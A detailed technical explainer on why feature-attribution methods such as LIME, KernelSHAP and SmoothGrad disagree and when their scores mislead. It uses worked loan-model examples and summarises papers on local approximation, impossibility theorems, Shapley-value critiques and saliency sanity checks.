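An explanation can also change when the bank switches methods for the same applicant and model. For f(x₁, x₂) = 1.5·x₁ + x₂² + x₁·x₂ at the input (1, 1), LIME and SHAP rank x₁ first, while SmoothGrad ranks x₂ first. Both rankings are valid because the methods measure different things. LIME and SHAP compare features present with features absent, and setting x₁ to 0 lowers the output by 2.5, against 2.0 for x₂. SmoothGrad measures the slope near the input, where raising x₁ from 1 to 1.1 adds 0.25 to the output and raising x₂ by the same amount adds 0.31. The rankings differ because x₂² is almost flat near 0 and steep near 1, so its slope at 1 is greater than its average slope from 0 to 1.

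The methods can disagree about a linear model too. Suppose the output is 2·x₁ + x₂ and an applicant has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 4. The slopes are 2 and 1, so SmoothGrad ranks x₁ first. Relative to a baseline of 0, the features contribute 2 and 4, so LIME and SHAP rank x₂ first. More generally, for a linear model with weights w, SmoothGrad returns w, while LIME and KernelSHAP return each weight multiplied by the feature's value (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022, *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*).

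The scores can even have opposite signs. If the average applicant in SHAP's background data has x₁ = 3, the SHAP score for x₁ is 2 × (1 − 3) = −4, although the slope is +2. Suppose x₁ is the number of accounts in good standing. The applicant has fewer than average, which lowers the model's output for her, and one more account would raise it. A loan officer who saw the two bar charts side by side could easily think one was wrong.

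### Three linear fits

Han and colleagues show that eight explanation methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and SmoothGrad, all fit a simple model g to the complex model f around an input x₀. They call this local function approximation:

g* = argmin over g in G of E[ ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from Z

Here ξ is a random change that turns x₀ into an altered copy, and Z is the distribution of these changes, which defines the neighbourhood. G is the family of simple models, in this case linear ones. The loss ℓ measures how badly g imitates f on one copy, and E is the average over all copies. A loss is valid only if its average is zero exactly when f and g agree on every copy. The three methods use these settings:

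| Method | Altered copy | Distribution of ξ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | x₀ ⊙ ξ, where each entry of ξ is 0 or 1 | Exponential kernel, which favours copies close to the original | Squared error |
| KernelSHAP | x₀ ⊙ ξ, where each entry of ξ is 0 or 1 | Shapley kernel, which favours copies with almost all or almost no features present | Squared error |
| SmoothGrad | x₀ + ξ, where ξ can take any values | Normal distribution with standard deviation σ | Gradient matching |

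The symbol ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, so a 0 in ξ replaces that feature with zero.

Gradient matching is the squared distance between the gradients of f and g. A linear model g has the same gradient everywhere, its weights w, so fitting it means finding the w that minimises the average of ‖∇f(x₀ + ξ) − w‖². The mean of a set of points has the smallest average squared distance to them, so the best w is the average gradient over the noisy copies of x₀, which is SmoothGrad's formula. This loss determines the slopes of g but not its intercept.

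The neighbourhood seems to matter more than the loss. C-LIME uses SmoothGrad's neighbourhood with LIME's squared error, and its expected scores equal SmoothGrad's if the model's output has no jumps. The difference in loss therefore can't explain why SmoothGrad disagrees with LIME on a smooth model. LIME and KernelSHAP differ only in how they weight their copies, and in the two-feature example their scores are just 0.17 apart for each feature.

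The framework describes simplified versions of the methods. It omits LIME's quartiles, feature selection and ridge penalty, and it sets absent features to zero instead of filling them in from background data. Han and colleagues also concede that LIME is not strictly function approximation when the model has continuous features, because the surrogate receives only zeros and ones. The score therefore includes the feature's value. If x₂ is 4, the surrogate's input for that feature is only 1, so its weight must be four times as large to produce the same output.

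To test the framework, they explained 100 predictions with the Captum library's versions of the methods and with their own versions built from the formula. One dataset contained countries' health and economic figures, with life expectancy as the output, and the other was FICO's home loan data. Each Captum method's explanations were closest to those from the matching version of the formula. SmoothGrad gave similar scores to plain gradients, and LIME gave similar scores to KernelSHAP. When the model was a linear regression, SmoothGrad recovered its weights, while LIME and KernelSHAP recovered the weights multiplied by the inputs, as expected from the theory.

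### A rule for choosing a method

Han and colleagues propose that if the complex model belongs to the simple family G, a good method should be able to return that model exactly. They use this principle, which they call model recovery, to recommend SmoothGrad or C-LIME for continuous features, and LIME or KernelSHAP for features that are naturally on or off, such as whether a word occurs in a text. They consider none of the eight methods suitable for other discrete features, which would include a count of late payments, and suggest designing new methods for them.

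On/off methods can miss the effect of a continuous feature when the model's output rises and falls. Take f(x) = sin(πx) at x = 1. The output is 0 both there and at x = 0, so removing the feature by setting it to 0 changes nothing, and LIME and KernelSHAP both score it 0. But the slope at x = 1 is about −3.1, and SmoothGrad with σ = 0.1 gives about −3.0. Someone who relied on the zero score would conclude that the feature has no effect on the prediction, although raising it slightly would lower the output considerably.

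Model recovery is less convincing as a general rule, because requiring a method to return the weights assumes that people need slopes. For a linear model, the weight multiplied by the feature's value is the feature's contribution compared with zero, and the refused applicant might reasonably want to know this rather than the slope.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The framework also leads to what Han and colleagues call a no-free-lunch theorem for explanation methods: if the complex model can't be copied exactly by a simple one, an explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood will be inaccurate in another. They first define the distance between f and the simple family as

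d(f, G) = min over g in G of [ max over x of ℓ(f, g, x) ]

This is the largest error of the best possible simple model, with the maximum taken over all inputs. Suppose an explanation g* has an error of at most ε everywhere in a neighbourhood Z₁. Then there is always another neighbourhood Z₂ in which

max over ξ₂ in Z₂ of ℓ(f, g*, x₀, ξ₂) ≥ d(f, G)

The proof constructs Z₂ in three steps:

1. Find the input x_adv at which g* has its largest error.
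2. Let Z₂ be the straight line from x₀ to x_adv, with every point on it equally likely.
3. The largest error on this line is the error at x_adv, which is the largest error of g* anywhere. No simple model can have a largest error below d(f, G), so g* can't either.

For example, let f(x) = x² for inputs from 0 to 2, and explain it at x₀ = 1 with the tangent line 2x − 1. The tangent line's squared error is at most 0.0001 within 0.1 of x₀. The best straight line over the whole range is 2x − 0.5, and its largest squared error, 0.25, is d(f, G). The tangent line has a squared error of 1 at x = 2, so the neighbourhood from 1 to 2 satisfies the theorem.

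The theorem is weaker than its name might suggest. Z₂ need not be close to the input in any ordinary sense, because x_adv can lie anywhere. An explanation of the loan model could be accurate for every realistic change to the applicant's finances and still count as a failure under the theorem because it is wrong for someone with 300 late payments. The theorem also concerns the largest error, not the typical one. In the example, the average squared error between 1 and 2 is 0.2, which is below d(f, G).

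The theorem does not explain all disagreement between methods. For a linear model, d(f, G) is zero and the theorem does not apply, but SmoothGrad and LIME still give different scores. The theorem also does not imply that all methods are equally good. Once a user has chosen a neighbourhood and a loss, some explanations fit the model better than others, and an explanation computed from too small a sample can be poor even in its own neighbourhood.

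Han and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a perturbation test on a neural network that predicts life expectancy. They used each method to find the least important features, altered those features and measured how much the prediction changed. A smaller change meant a better result. When they replaced the features with zero, LIME, KernelSHAP and the other methods that multiply the input did best. When they added normally distributed noise, SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best. They found the same pattern with the most important features and on the loan data.

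This result was almost guaranteed by the design, since each group of methods did best on the kind of change it uses to compute its scores. A benchmark that deletes features will tend to favour LIME and SHAP, and one that adds noise will tend to favour SmoothGrad, so neither can establish which method is best overall.

### How often explanations disagree in practice

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, all regular users of methods such as LIME and SHAP. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often found that the methods disagreed. The 84% therefore applies to people who compare explanations, not to data scientists in general.

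Almost all the participants (24 of 25) thought that the scores themselves were not directly comparable between methods. They cared about which features came top, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. To see how they differ, suppose one method gives the refused applicant the imaginary scores from the first section (debt ratio −0.14, late payments −0.09, age of accounts +0.03, accounts in good standing +0.02). Another method, also imaginary, gives late payments −0.8, debt ratio −0.5, accounts in good standing +0.3 and age of accounts +0.1. With k = 2, the measures are:

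| Measure | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k features that appear in both lists | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share that appear in both lists at the same position | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both lists with the same sign | 1 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the two rankings | 0.6 |
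| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of all feature pairs in the same order | 0.67 |

Saying that two explanations "agree" therefore means little without specifying the measure. Agreement scores also depend on the number of features. On the COMPAS dataset, which has seven features, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five. Two random sets of five would have an average feature agreement of 0.71, so a score of 0.8 would be only slightly better than chance.

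They applied the measures to six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, SmoothGrad, plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, and Integrated Gradients. The four datasets were COMPAS, German Credit, a set of news sentences and a set of photographs. To limit sampling error, they increased the number of copies until the scores hardly changed. For COMPAS, they calculated exact Shapley values from all 128 coalitions, so random sampling of coalitions could not have caused any disagreement there.

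#### Tables

SmoothGrad agreed strongly with plain gradients on COMPAS but disagreed strongly with Integrated Gradients and with gradients multiplied by the input. This fits the framework, because SmoothGrad and plain gradients measure slopes, while the other two multiply slopes by the feature's value. For the neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants, so features that one method ranked high tended to be ranked low by the other. The methods generally disagreed more on German Credit, which has 20 features.

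#### Text

LIME's rank correlation with the other methods was about 0.4 to 0.6, and KernelSHAP's was about 0.2 to 0.4. SmoothGrad correlated more closely with the other gradient methods than with LIME or KernelSHAP. For most pairs of methods, fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words had the same rank. *Order in the Court* (2021) reported a similar result a year earlier. It compared LIME with five other kinds of explanation on language tasks and in most cases found no agreement.

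KernelSHAP's lower correlations are surprising, since the framework puts it close to LIME. Sampling error may partly explain them. The sentences averaged about 44 words, and Krishna and colleagues used 500 coalitions, or about 11 per word. They judged convergence by the straight-line distance between lists of scores, which can be small even when the ranks change.

#### Images

LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely on photographs, with a rank correlation of 0.90 and a feature agreement of 0.95. Both scored superpixels that followed the outlines of labelled objects, so each picture probably had few features to rank. Krishna and colleagues did not compare SmoothGrad with either method here because SmoothGrad scores individual pixels. Its rank correlation with Integrated Gradients was only 0.001. The two maps may still have highlighted the same objects, because neighbouring pixels can change rank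 without altering the overall picture much.

### False explanations or different neighbourhoods?

The methods disagreed about as much for neural networks as for logistic regression, or more. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models are harder to approximate, so different methods may produce "differently false explanations". Han and colleagues propose instead that each explanation can be accurate within its own neighbourhood of inputs.

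The results on tables fit the second account better, because the pairs that agreed were the ones that measure similar quantities. Greater disagreement on neural networks fits both accounts, since explanations from different neighbourhoods can differ more when the model is more curved. The second account explains why accurate explanations can disagree, but it doesn't establish that any particular explanation is accurate. LIME and KernelSHAP's agreement on photographs is also weak evidence that either is right, because they use similar neighbourhoods and could share the same fault.

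### What practitioners do about it

Krishna and colleagues also surveyed 24 or 25 data scientists and researchers online (the paper gives both numbers). Each participant saw five pairs of explanations of a neural network trained on COMPAS. According to the paper's appendix, Krishna and colleagues picked, for each pair of methods, the defendant for whom the two explanations had the highest rank correlation. Even so, participants judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of cases.

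When participants saw a disagreement, they could choose one of the two explanations or answer that it depends. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, but gradients multiplied by the input in only 7.0%. A third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date, and 32% were that one explanation matched their intuition better. Relying on intuition is risky because it favours explanations that seem plausible over ones that are faithful to the model. Arguably the best answer came from a participant who said the choice depends on whether one wants a comparison with a baseline or the model's immediate local behaviour.

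The paper's most quoted figure is the 86% of responses in which participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or had no way to resolve disagreements. Only the 14 people who had met disagreements in their everyday work answered this question, so 86% is about 12 people. The other two proposed using a measure of faithfulness. In the journal version, which has the same title, Krishna, Han and their co-authors (2024) conclude more cautiously that practitioners often use ad hoc heuristics.

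Measures of faithfulness don't resolve the disagreement either. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* points out that there are so many of these measures that users still don't know how to proceed. The choice of test can also determine which method comes out best, as the life expectancy experiment showed.

### Naming the question first

Under this framework, users can address the disagreement by deciding what the explanation should describe before they choose a method. If the applicant asks why her output is below the average, SHAP with past applicants as the background gives a relevant comparison. If she asks what would happen if she reduced her debts slightly, she needs a slope, which SmoothGrad or C-LIME could estimate. A developer who wants to know which words would change a text classifier's output most if removed can use LIME. In each case, the other methods' scores may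 be correct but irrelevant to the question.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, develop this idea in a survey of 105 works. They argue that asking which of two explanations is correct usually makes no sense until someone specifies the assumptions behind them. They organise these assumptions into five choices:

- what it means for a feature to be absent
- the reference with which the method compares the input
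- the path along which it adds up gradients
- the distribution of perturbations
- the rule for passing a quantity back through a network

The survey ends with a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. For the bank, the first, second and fourth choices matter most, because LIME, SmoothGrad and KernelSHAP don't use the other two.

One method can give different explanations under different settings, so naming the method is not enough. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection in radar images, also treats these settings as a source of disagreement. In the two-feature example, changing SHAP's background row from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) turns a clear lead for x₁ into a tie. A bank that reports "SHAP values" should therefore also report its background data.

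People with a precise question sometimes don't need an attribution method. If the applicant wants to know whether paying off a third of her debts would have changed the decision, the bank can enter the lower debt ratio and run the model once. The result has no sampling error and answers her exact question. Attribution methods are more useful when people don't yet know which changes to ask about, or when there are too many to try.

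### Combining explanations

Another response is to average the conflicting explanations. In the two-feature example, suppose the bank scales each method's scores to a length of 1 so that their units don't matter, and then takes the mean:

| Methods in the average | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, SHAP and SmoothGrad | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| C-LIME, SHAP and SmoothGrad | 0.69 | 0.71 |

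Replacing LIME with C-LIME in the average reverses the ranking, because the average then contains one on/off method and two slope methods instead of two on/off methods and one slope method. The top feature depends on which kind has the majority, and the mean measures neither the effect of removing a feature nor the effect of changing it slightly. Averaging several runs of one method does not have this problem, because all the runs estimate the same quantity.

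In 2025, Vascotto and colleagues trained a nearest-neighbour classifier, a random forest and a neural network on the same data and explained each with a method suited to it. They then scaled the explanations to equal length and averaged them. If one model predicted the opposite class, they reversed the signs of the scores in its explanation before averaging. Averaging moved the scores towards zero for features on which the explanations strongly conflicted. The researchers call their results preliminary.

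Their average might help someone who wants to know which patterns several models find in the data, but it is a poor explanation of a refusal, because only one of the models made the decision. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that, across 20 datasets, 76.8% of pairs of models that made the same prediction differed on at least one of the top three features, and 8.0% shared none of the three. The paper attributes this to real differences between the models. In one case, a person's sex could be among the top three features for logistic regression but not for XGBoost, although both models made the same prediction. An average could hide that difference from someone checking either model for discrimination.

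### Reporting the disagreement

The bank could instead show the conflicting explanations and state how far they agree. This is more honest than an average, but it leaves the reader to choose, and the survey suggests that many would choose by habit or intuition. It also lets the bank pick whichever method gives the most convenient reason. Committing to a method and its settings before seeing any explanations would prevent this.

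*GRANITE* (2026) proposes a more informative report, based on finding regions of the input space where explanations agree, so that users know where the choice between them matters. The paper counts two explanations as disagreeing only if they have the same aim, such as scoring single features for one prediction, and differ only in how they treat absent features or the joint effects of several features. This excludes comparisons between explanations meant to describe different things.

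For the loan model, such a report might state that the explanations agree for applicants with ordinary credit histories but not for those with very high debts. The bank could then worry less about its choice of method when giving reasons to the first group, and run extra checks on the second. Agreement would still not guarantee faithful explanations, since methods that make the same unrealistic copies of an applicant can all produce the same errors.

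## Does a high score mean that the model relies on the feature?

A bank that has chosen a method and its settings still needs to know what it can conclude from a high score. A model with a single feature is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose the output rises by 2 for each unit of x up to x = 4 and then falls by 1 per unit:

f(x) = 2x for x ≤ 4, and f(x) = 12 − x for x > 4

For example, x could be an applicant's credit-card balance in thousands of dollars, where the model treats a moderate balance as a sign of experience and a large one as a risk. At x = 5 the output is 7. With a single background row of 0, the SHAP score is f(5) − f(0) = +7. LIME with on/off parts also gives +7, because without a penalty its surrogate fits the only two possible inputs exactly. But the slope at 5 is −1, so an applicant who increased her balance because of this score would lower the model's output.

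SmoothGrad's score depends on the noise. The gradient is 2 at noisy copies below 4 and −1 at the others, so the expected score is 3·Φ(−1/σ) − 1, where Φ(−1/σ) is the share of copies below 4:

| Noise σ | Share of copies below 4 | SmoothGrad score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | −0.93 |
| 1 | 16% | −0.52 |
| 2.3 | 33% | 0.00 |
| 5 | 42% | +0.26 |

C-LIME has the same expected scores. SHAP's +7 is still correct as a comparison with a balance of 0. A score of zero can also mislead. With a background row with a balance of 3.5, where the output is also 7, SHAP would give the balance a score of 0, even though it is the model's only feature.

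### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, show that this problem is general. They consider a user who sees a feature's score and wants to know how the output responds when that feature changes a little. Their theorems apply to methods with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the gap between the model's output and its average over the background (local accuracy, in Lundberg and Lee's terms).
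- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

The theorems also need two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around the input, and part of the background must lie outside the range of changes that the user is asking about. Second, the models that the user considers possible must include some that behave in any chosen way near the input and follow simple bent lines elsewhere. Ordinary ReLU neural networks satisfy the second assumption because their outputs consist of linear pieces, but linear models do not. The theorems as stated do not cover decision trees, which produce steps instead of sloping lines, but a similar argument would probably work for them.

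The proof uses the model's freedom to do anything far from the input. Three models with an output of 7 at x = 5 illustrate it, again with a background of 0:

| Model | Output at 0 | SHAP score at 5 | Slope at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x up to 4, then 12 − x | 0 | +7 | −1 |
| 1.4x | 0 | +7 | +1.4 |
| 12 − x | 12 | −5 | −1 |

The first two models have the same score but opposite slopes. The first and third give the same output for every balance above 4, yet their scores differ by 12. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near the input and any score, the rich set contains a model with both.

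Their phrase "random guessing" means that, in the worst case, the score is no more reliable than a coin flip. Suppose a loan officer uses the score to decide whether a higher balance would lower the output. Her sensitivity is the lowest probability, across the models in the set for which this is true, that she answers yes. Her specificity is the lowest probability, across the models for which it is false, that she answers no. When she sees +7, she has to answer the same way for the first two models in the table. If she answers yes with probability h, her sensitivity is at most h and her specificity at most 1 − h, so the two cannot add up to more than 1, which is the total she would get by flipping a coin.

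This is a worst case, so the score could still be a good guide for most models that people train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore add a result about averages. They take models of the form f(x) = a·xⁿ − x, draw a from a standard normal distribution, and explain the input x = 1. They state that the sign of the SHAP score differs from the sign of the slope for 25–50% of the models if the average of xⁿ over the background is between 1/2 and 1.

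The lower limit needs a further condition, such as a background with an average of 0. For n = 2 and a background split equally between −0.8 and 0.8, the SHAP score and the slope differ in sign for 31% of the models. With a single background row of 0.8, which also meets the stated condition, they differ in sign for only 2%, because that row is close to the input.

SmoothGrad and LIME are not complete, so the theorems do not cover them, but that does not guarantee that they are reliable. In the one-feature example, SmoothGrad has the wrong sign when σ is 5, and on/off LIME gives the same +7 as SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that for a small enough range of changes, a plain gradient correctly shows whether the output is sensitive to the feature. The theorems are more specific than Han and colleagues' no-free-lunch result, which only guarantees an error in some neighbourhood, possibly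 a distant one.

The theorems matter because people use SHAP scores to answer questions about changes, although the scores were never meant to be slopes. The theorems do not show that SHAP divides the gap from the background incorrectly. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival results. With a background of 3.5, the same reasoning would lead a bank to conclude that the card balance has no effect.

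### Two tasks on eight datasets

To see whether the problem occurs in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. Five datasets were tables, including one of credit approvals, and three were sets of small images. For 20 test inputs per dataset, they asked two questions about individual features. The first was whether raising the feature would give a higher output than lowering it, which an applicant needs to know to improve her result. The second was whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature, which a developer would ask about a feature the model ought to ignore. They found the true answers by changing the feature in small steps, up to 10% of its range in each direction, and running the network each time.

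SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than that on some of the tables, but in many other cases they did not. On images, every method was close to random guessing.

These results agree with the theorems, but both questions concern small changes, which favours the local methods. The experiment used a version of LIME close to C-LIME, so its results do not apply to LIME with quartiles. The image results may have little relevance to normal use, since the researchers tested individual pixels, while people usually look at whole highlighted regions.

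Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend defining the question first and then running the model on changed inputs. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features changed together. In their example with ten features, the user wants to know whether changing the features by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. The example assumes that the output can't change faster than the inputs. With about 20,000 model runs, the user detects such a change more than 90% of the time and never gets a false positive.

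### High Shapley values for irrelevant features

Xuanxiang Huang, Joao Marques-Silva and colleagues criticise SHAP on different grounds. They ask which features are needed to guarantee a prediction. They call a feature relevant if its value belongs to at least one minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction whatever the other features are, and irrelevant otherwise.

A bank's rule for credit limits can show how SHAP conflicts with this definition (the figures are imaginary):

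| | Existing loan | No existing loan |
|---|---|---|
| Student | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Not a student | $0 | $4,000 |

A student with an existing loan is guaranteed the limit of $1,000 by her student status, whether or not she has the loan. If all four combinations are equally common in the background, the average limit is $1,500, so her SHAP scores must add up to −$500. When student status is added first, the expected limit falls from $1,500 to $1,000, and adding the loan changes nothing. When the loan is added first, the expected limit falls to $500, and student status then raises it to $1,000. Averaged over the two orders, the SHAP score is (−500 + 500)/2 = 0 for student status and (0 − 1,000)/2 = −500 for the loan.

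SHAP therefore assigns the whole reduction to the irrelevant feature. The customer's limit would stay at $1,000 if she paid off her loan, but it would fall to zero if she stopped being a student.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that irrelevant features can have non-zero scores and even outrank relevant ones, while relevant features can have scores of zero. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) describes a decision tree in which the feature with the largest absolute score is irrelevant. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes/no functions with any number of variables. These results concern exact Shapley values, so a larger sample would not fix these faults.

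In SHAP's defence, the score of −$500 correctly describes the loan's average effect on the limit across the background. The critics' definition is also strict. Nearly every feature can affect the exact output of a smooth model such as a logistic regression, so asking which features guarantee the output only makes sense for a decision or a range of outputs. It is also unclear how often the faults matter in practice, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves to future research which functions have them. Still, the examples disprove the claim that a high SHAP score always identifies a feature on which the particular prediction depends.

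The scores in the credit-limit example result from how v(S), the value of a coalition, is defined, not from the averaging rule. If v(S) were 1 when the coalition's features guarantee the limit and 0 otherwise, the same Shapley formula would give student status a score of 1 and the loan a score of 0. These scores would agree with the critics' definition in this example, but checking what a coalition guarantees is much harder for a large network than averaging a sample of outputs.

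### Which values should replace absent features?

A related dispute concerns the values that SHAP fills in for absent features. Suppose half of a bank's applicants have both high debts and late payments, and the other half have neither. The model outputs a risk of 1 for high debts and 0 for low debts, and it ignores late payments. For an applicant with both problems, the two main approaches give these scores:

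| Source of the absent values | Debts | Late payments |
|---|---|---|
| The whole background, ignoring the known features | 0.5 | 0 |
| Only people who share the known features | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, review the faults of both approaches. The second approach, called conditional, divides credit between correlated features even if the model uses only one of them. The first, called marginal, avoids that mistake but runs the model on people who do not exist, such as those with high debts and no late payments.

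This matters because a model's behaviour on such people is almost arbitrary. A second model that used late payments and ignored debts would give every real applicant the same output as the first, but the marginal scores would be reversed. Taufiq and colleagues recount how Slack and colleagues used this weakness to hide discrimination by building models that relied entirely on a sensitive feature such as race for real people but behaved differently on SHAP's artificial copies. As a result, the sensitive feature received no credit.

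Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal approach on causal grounds. They argue that the value of a coalition should measure the effect of setting the model's inputs. Setting the debt input to "high" does not change anyone's payment record, whereas learning that someone has high debts also tells the bank something about her payments. This argument seems right when the question is only whether the model uses a feature, and the marginal score of 0 for late payments is then correct.

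Taufiq and colleagues propose a compromise called ManifoldShap. It sets the inputs as in the marginal approach but counts only the copies that resemble real data, which a separate classifier has to identify. In their experiments, it was less sensitive to correlations than earlier methods that also avoid unrealistic inputs. It could not help in the example above, where the only realistic applicants have both problems or neither. ManifoldShap would give each feature 0.25, as the conditional approach does.

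### Relevant features that LIME misses

LIME can give a score of zero to a feature that has a large effect. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, studied LIME on a known model, f(x) = 10·x₁ − 10·x₂, with eight more features that the model ignores. With a kernel width of 1, LIME's average scores were about 11.4 for x₁, −4.1 for x₂ and 0 for the rest. The score of x₁ was almost three times the size of the score of x₂, although their weights in the model are equally large. With a width of 0.53, the score of x₂ became zero.

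LIME can miss a feature that the model relies on because it compares copies inside the input's quartile with copies outside it. Suppose a feature has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the input's value is 0.43, in the quartile from 0 to 0.67. LIME draws its copies around 0, and the kernel gives more weight to those near 0.43, so the weighted copies are centred between these two values. With a kernel width of 0.53, the centre is 0.34, the middle of the quartile. The copies inside the quartile then have the same weighted average as the copies outside it, so LIME finds no effect, however large the feature's weight in the model. With a narrower kernel, the score would have the wrong sign.

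This analysis used a modified version of LIME, in which the kernel measures distances between the actual feature values. The library's default kernel only counts how many features have moved out of their original quartiles. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), Garreau and von Luxburg analysed the default version and found that the kernel width does not affect the scores for a linear model. The cancellation therefore does not occur for linear models with the default kernel.

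The number of bins can still cancel a feature, though. LIME's score for a linear model is the feature's weight multiplied by a gap, namely the average value in the input's bin minus the average over the other bins. Suppose the values are spread evenly from −10 to 10 and the input is 1:

| Bins | Average value in each bin | Input's bin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −7.5, −2.5, 2.5, 7.5 | 0 to 5 | 3.3 |
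| 5 | −8, −4, 0, 4, 8 | −2 to 2 | 0 |

When Garreau and von Luxburg changed the number of bins from four to five for a model with ten features, all ten scores fell to nearly zero. These low scores are somewhat reasonable, because the input is close to the average and its SHAP scores would also be small. But they don't show that the model ignores the features.

Kernel width matters for curved models, even with the default kernel. Garreau and von Luxburg found that the sign of a score could change with the width when they explained a model trained on wine data. In *s-LIME*, Gaudel and colleagues (2022) explained a random forest trained on wine data, and every feature scored zero at a width of 0.1. At that width, a copy with one feature in a different bin has a weight of about 10⁻²², so LIME has practically nothing to compare with the original. Increasing the width from 0.75 to 100 changed the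 order of the features. Garreau and von Luxburg advise using a large width and consider the library's default satisfactory.

Their analysis also found that, apart from sampling noise, LIME gives a score of zero to any feature that the model does not use. If a bank's model ignores late payments, LIME would therefore not attribute a decision to them, even if they correlate with debts. SmoothGrad and marginal SHAP avoid this error too. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) proves that LIME without bins recovers the weights of a linear model if the sample is large enough. However, Garreau and von Luxburg found that the bins can produce misleading scores for decision trees.

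#### Missing patches in images

The image version of LIME can also miss important features because, by default, it removes a superpixel by filling it with its average colour. If a network recognises a swimming pool by a patch of even blue, filling the patch with its average colour hardly changes the picture. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, conclude from their formula for LIME's scores that an important superpixel could score close to zero in such cases.

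They also tested a simple detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is bright and 0 otherwise. LIME highlighted the correct superpixels, but their scores depended on how it had divided the picture. If the shape lay within one superpixel, that superpixel scored about 1. If the shape was spread over four, each scored about 1/8, because a superpixel affects the output only when the other three are present, and each of those is missing from half of the copies. A superpixel can therefore score low even when the detector cannot output 1 without it.

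### Tests of SmoothGrad on images

Researchers have mostly tested SmoothGrad on image networks, for which nobody knows the correct map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a minimum requirement. A network's weights contain what it has learned, so replacing them with random numbers should change the explanation. They randomised the weights all at once, one layer at a time, or cumulatively from the last layer towards the first, and compared the maps before and after. They also compared maps from a normal network with maps from one trained on shuffled labels, as *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes.

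SmoothGrad passes the first test, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). Its map changes greatly, but into a noisy picture of the object's edges rather than pure noise. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied the gradient by the input, the outline of a bird stayed visible throughout. Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps barely depended on the weights.

Passing a test of whether an explanation changes with the model's weights is weak evidence of faithfulness. The gradient of w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ is (w₁, w₂), so it has to change when the weights do. A program that used the weights to seed a random picture would also pass.

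Failing the test may not prove much either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the result depends on the images. Its experiments used pictures of several objects, where only one object determined the correct label. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the right object, and both gave clearly different maps for a random network. A picture with only one object makes a harder test, probably because even a random network responds to that object's edges. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) again found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified respond to randomised weights, but noted that some of its results depend on how the researcher randomises the weights.

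#### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, used a more demanding test, called remove and retrain (ROAR). It has three steps:

1. Use the explanation method to find the most important pixels in every image of a dataset.
2. Remove those pixels.
3. Train a new network on the damaged images and measure how far its accuracy falls.

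A larger fall in accuracy means that the explanation method did better. Without retraining, accuracy might fall only because the original network had never seen images with missing pixels.

Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than a random choice of pixels, and sometimes did worse. Averaging maps with SmoothGrad was no better than using a single map, and sometimes worse, despite needing far more computation. But two variants, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each gradient before averaging, and VarGrad calculates the variance of the gradients across the noisy copies.

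Hooker and colleagues leave the reason for this difference to future research. It may arise because positive and negative gradients cancel in an ordinary average. In the one-feature example with σ = 2.3, a third of the copies have a gradient of 2 and the rest have −1, so SmoothGrad gives 0. SmoothGrad-Squared gives (4 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2, which shows that the feature matters but not whether the applicant should raise or lower it.

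ROAR is an imperfect measure of faithfulness because an accurate map could get a poor result. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, point out that the positions of the missing pixels give the new network additional cues. If a method removes exactly the pixels of a bird, the hole is bird-shaped, and the new network can learn to recognise that shape.

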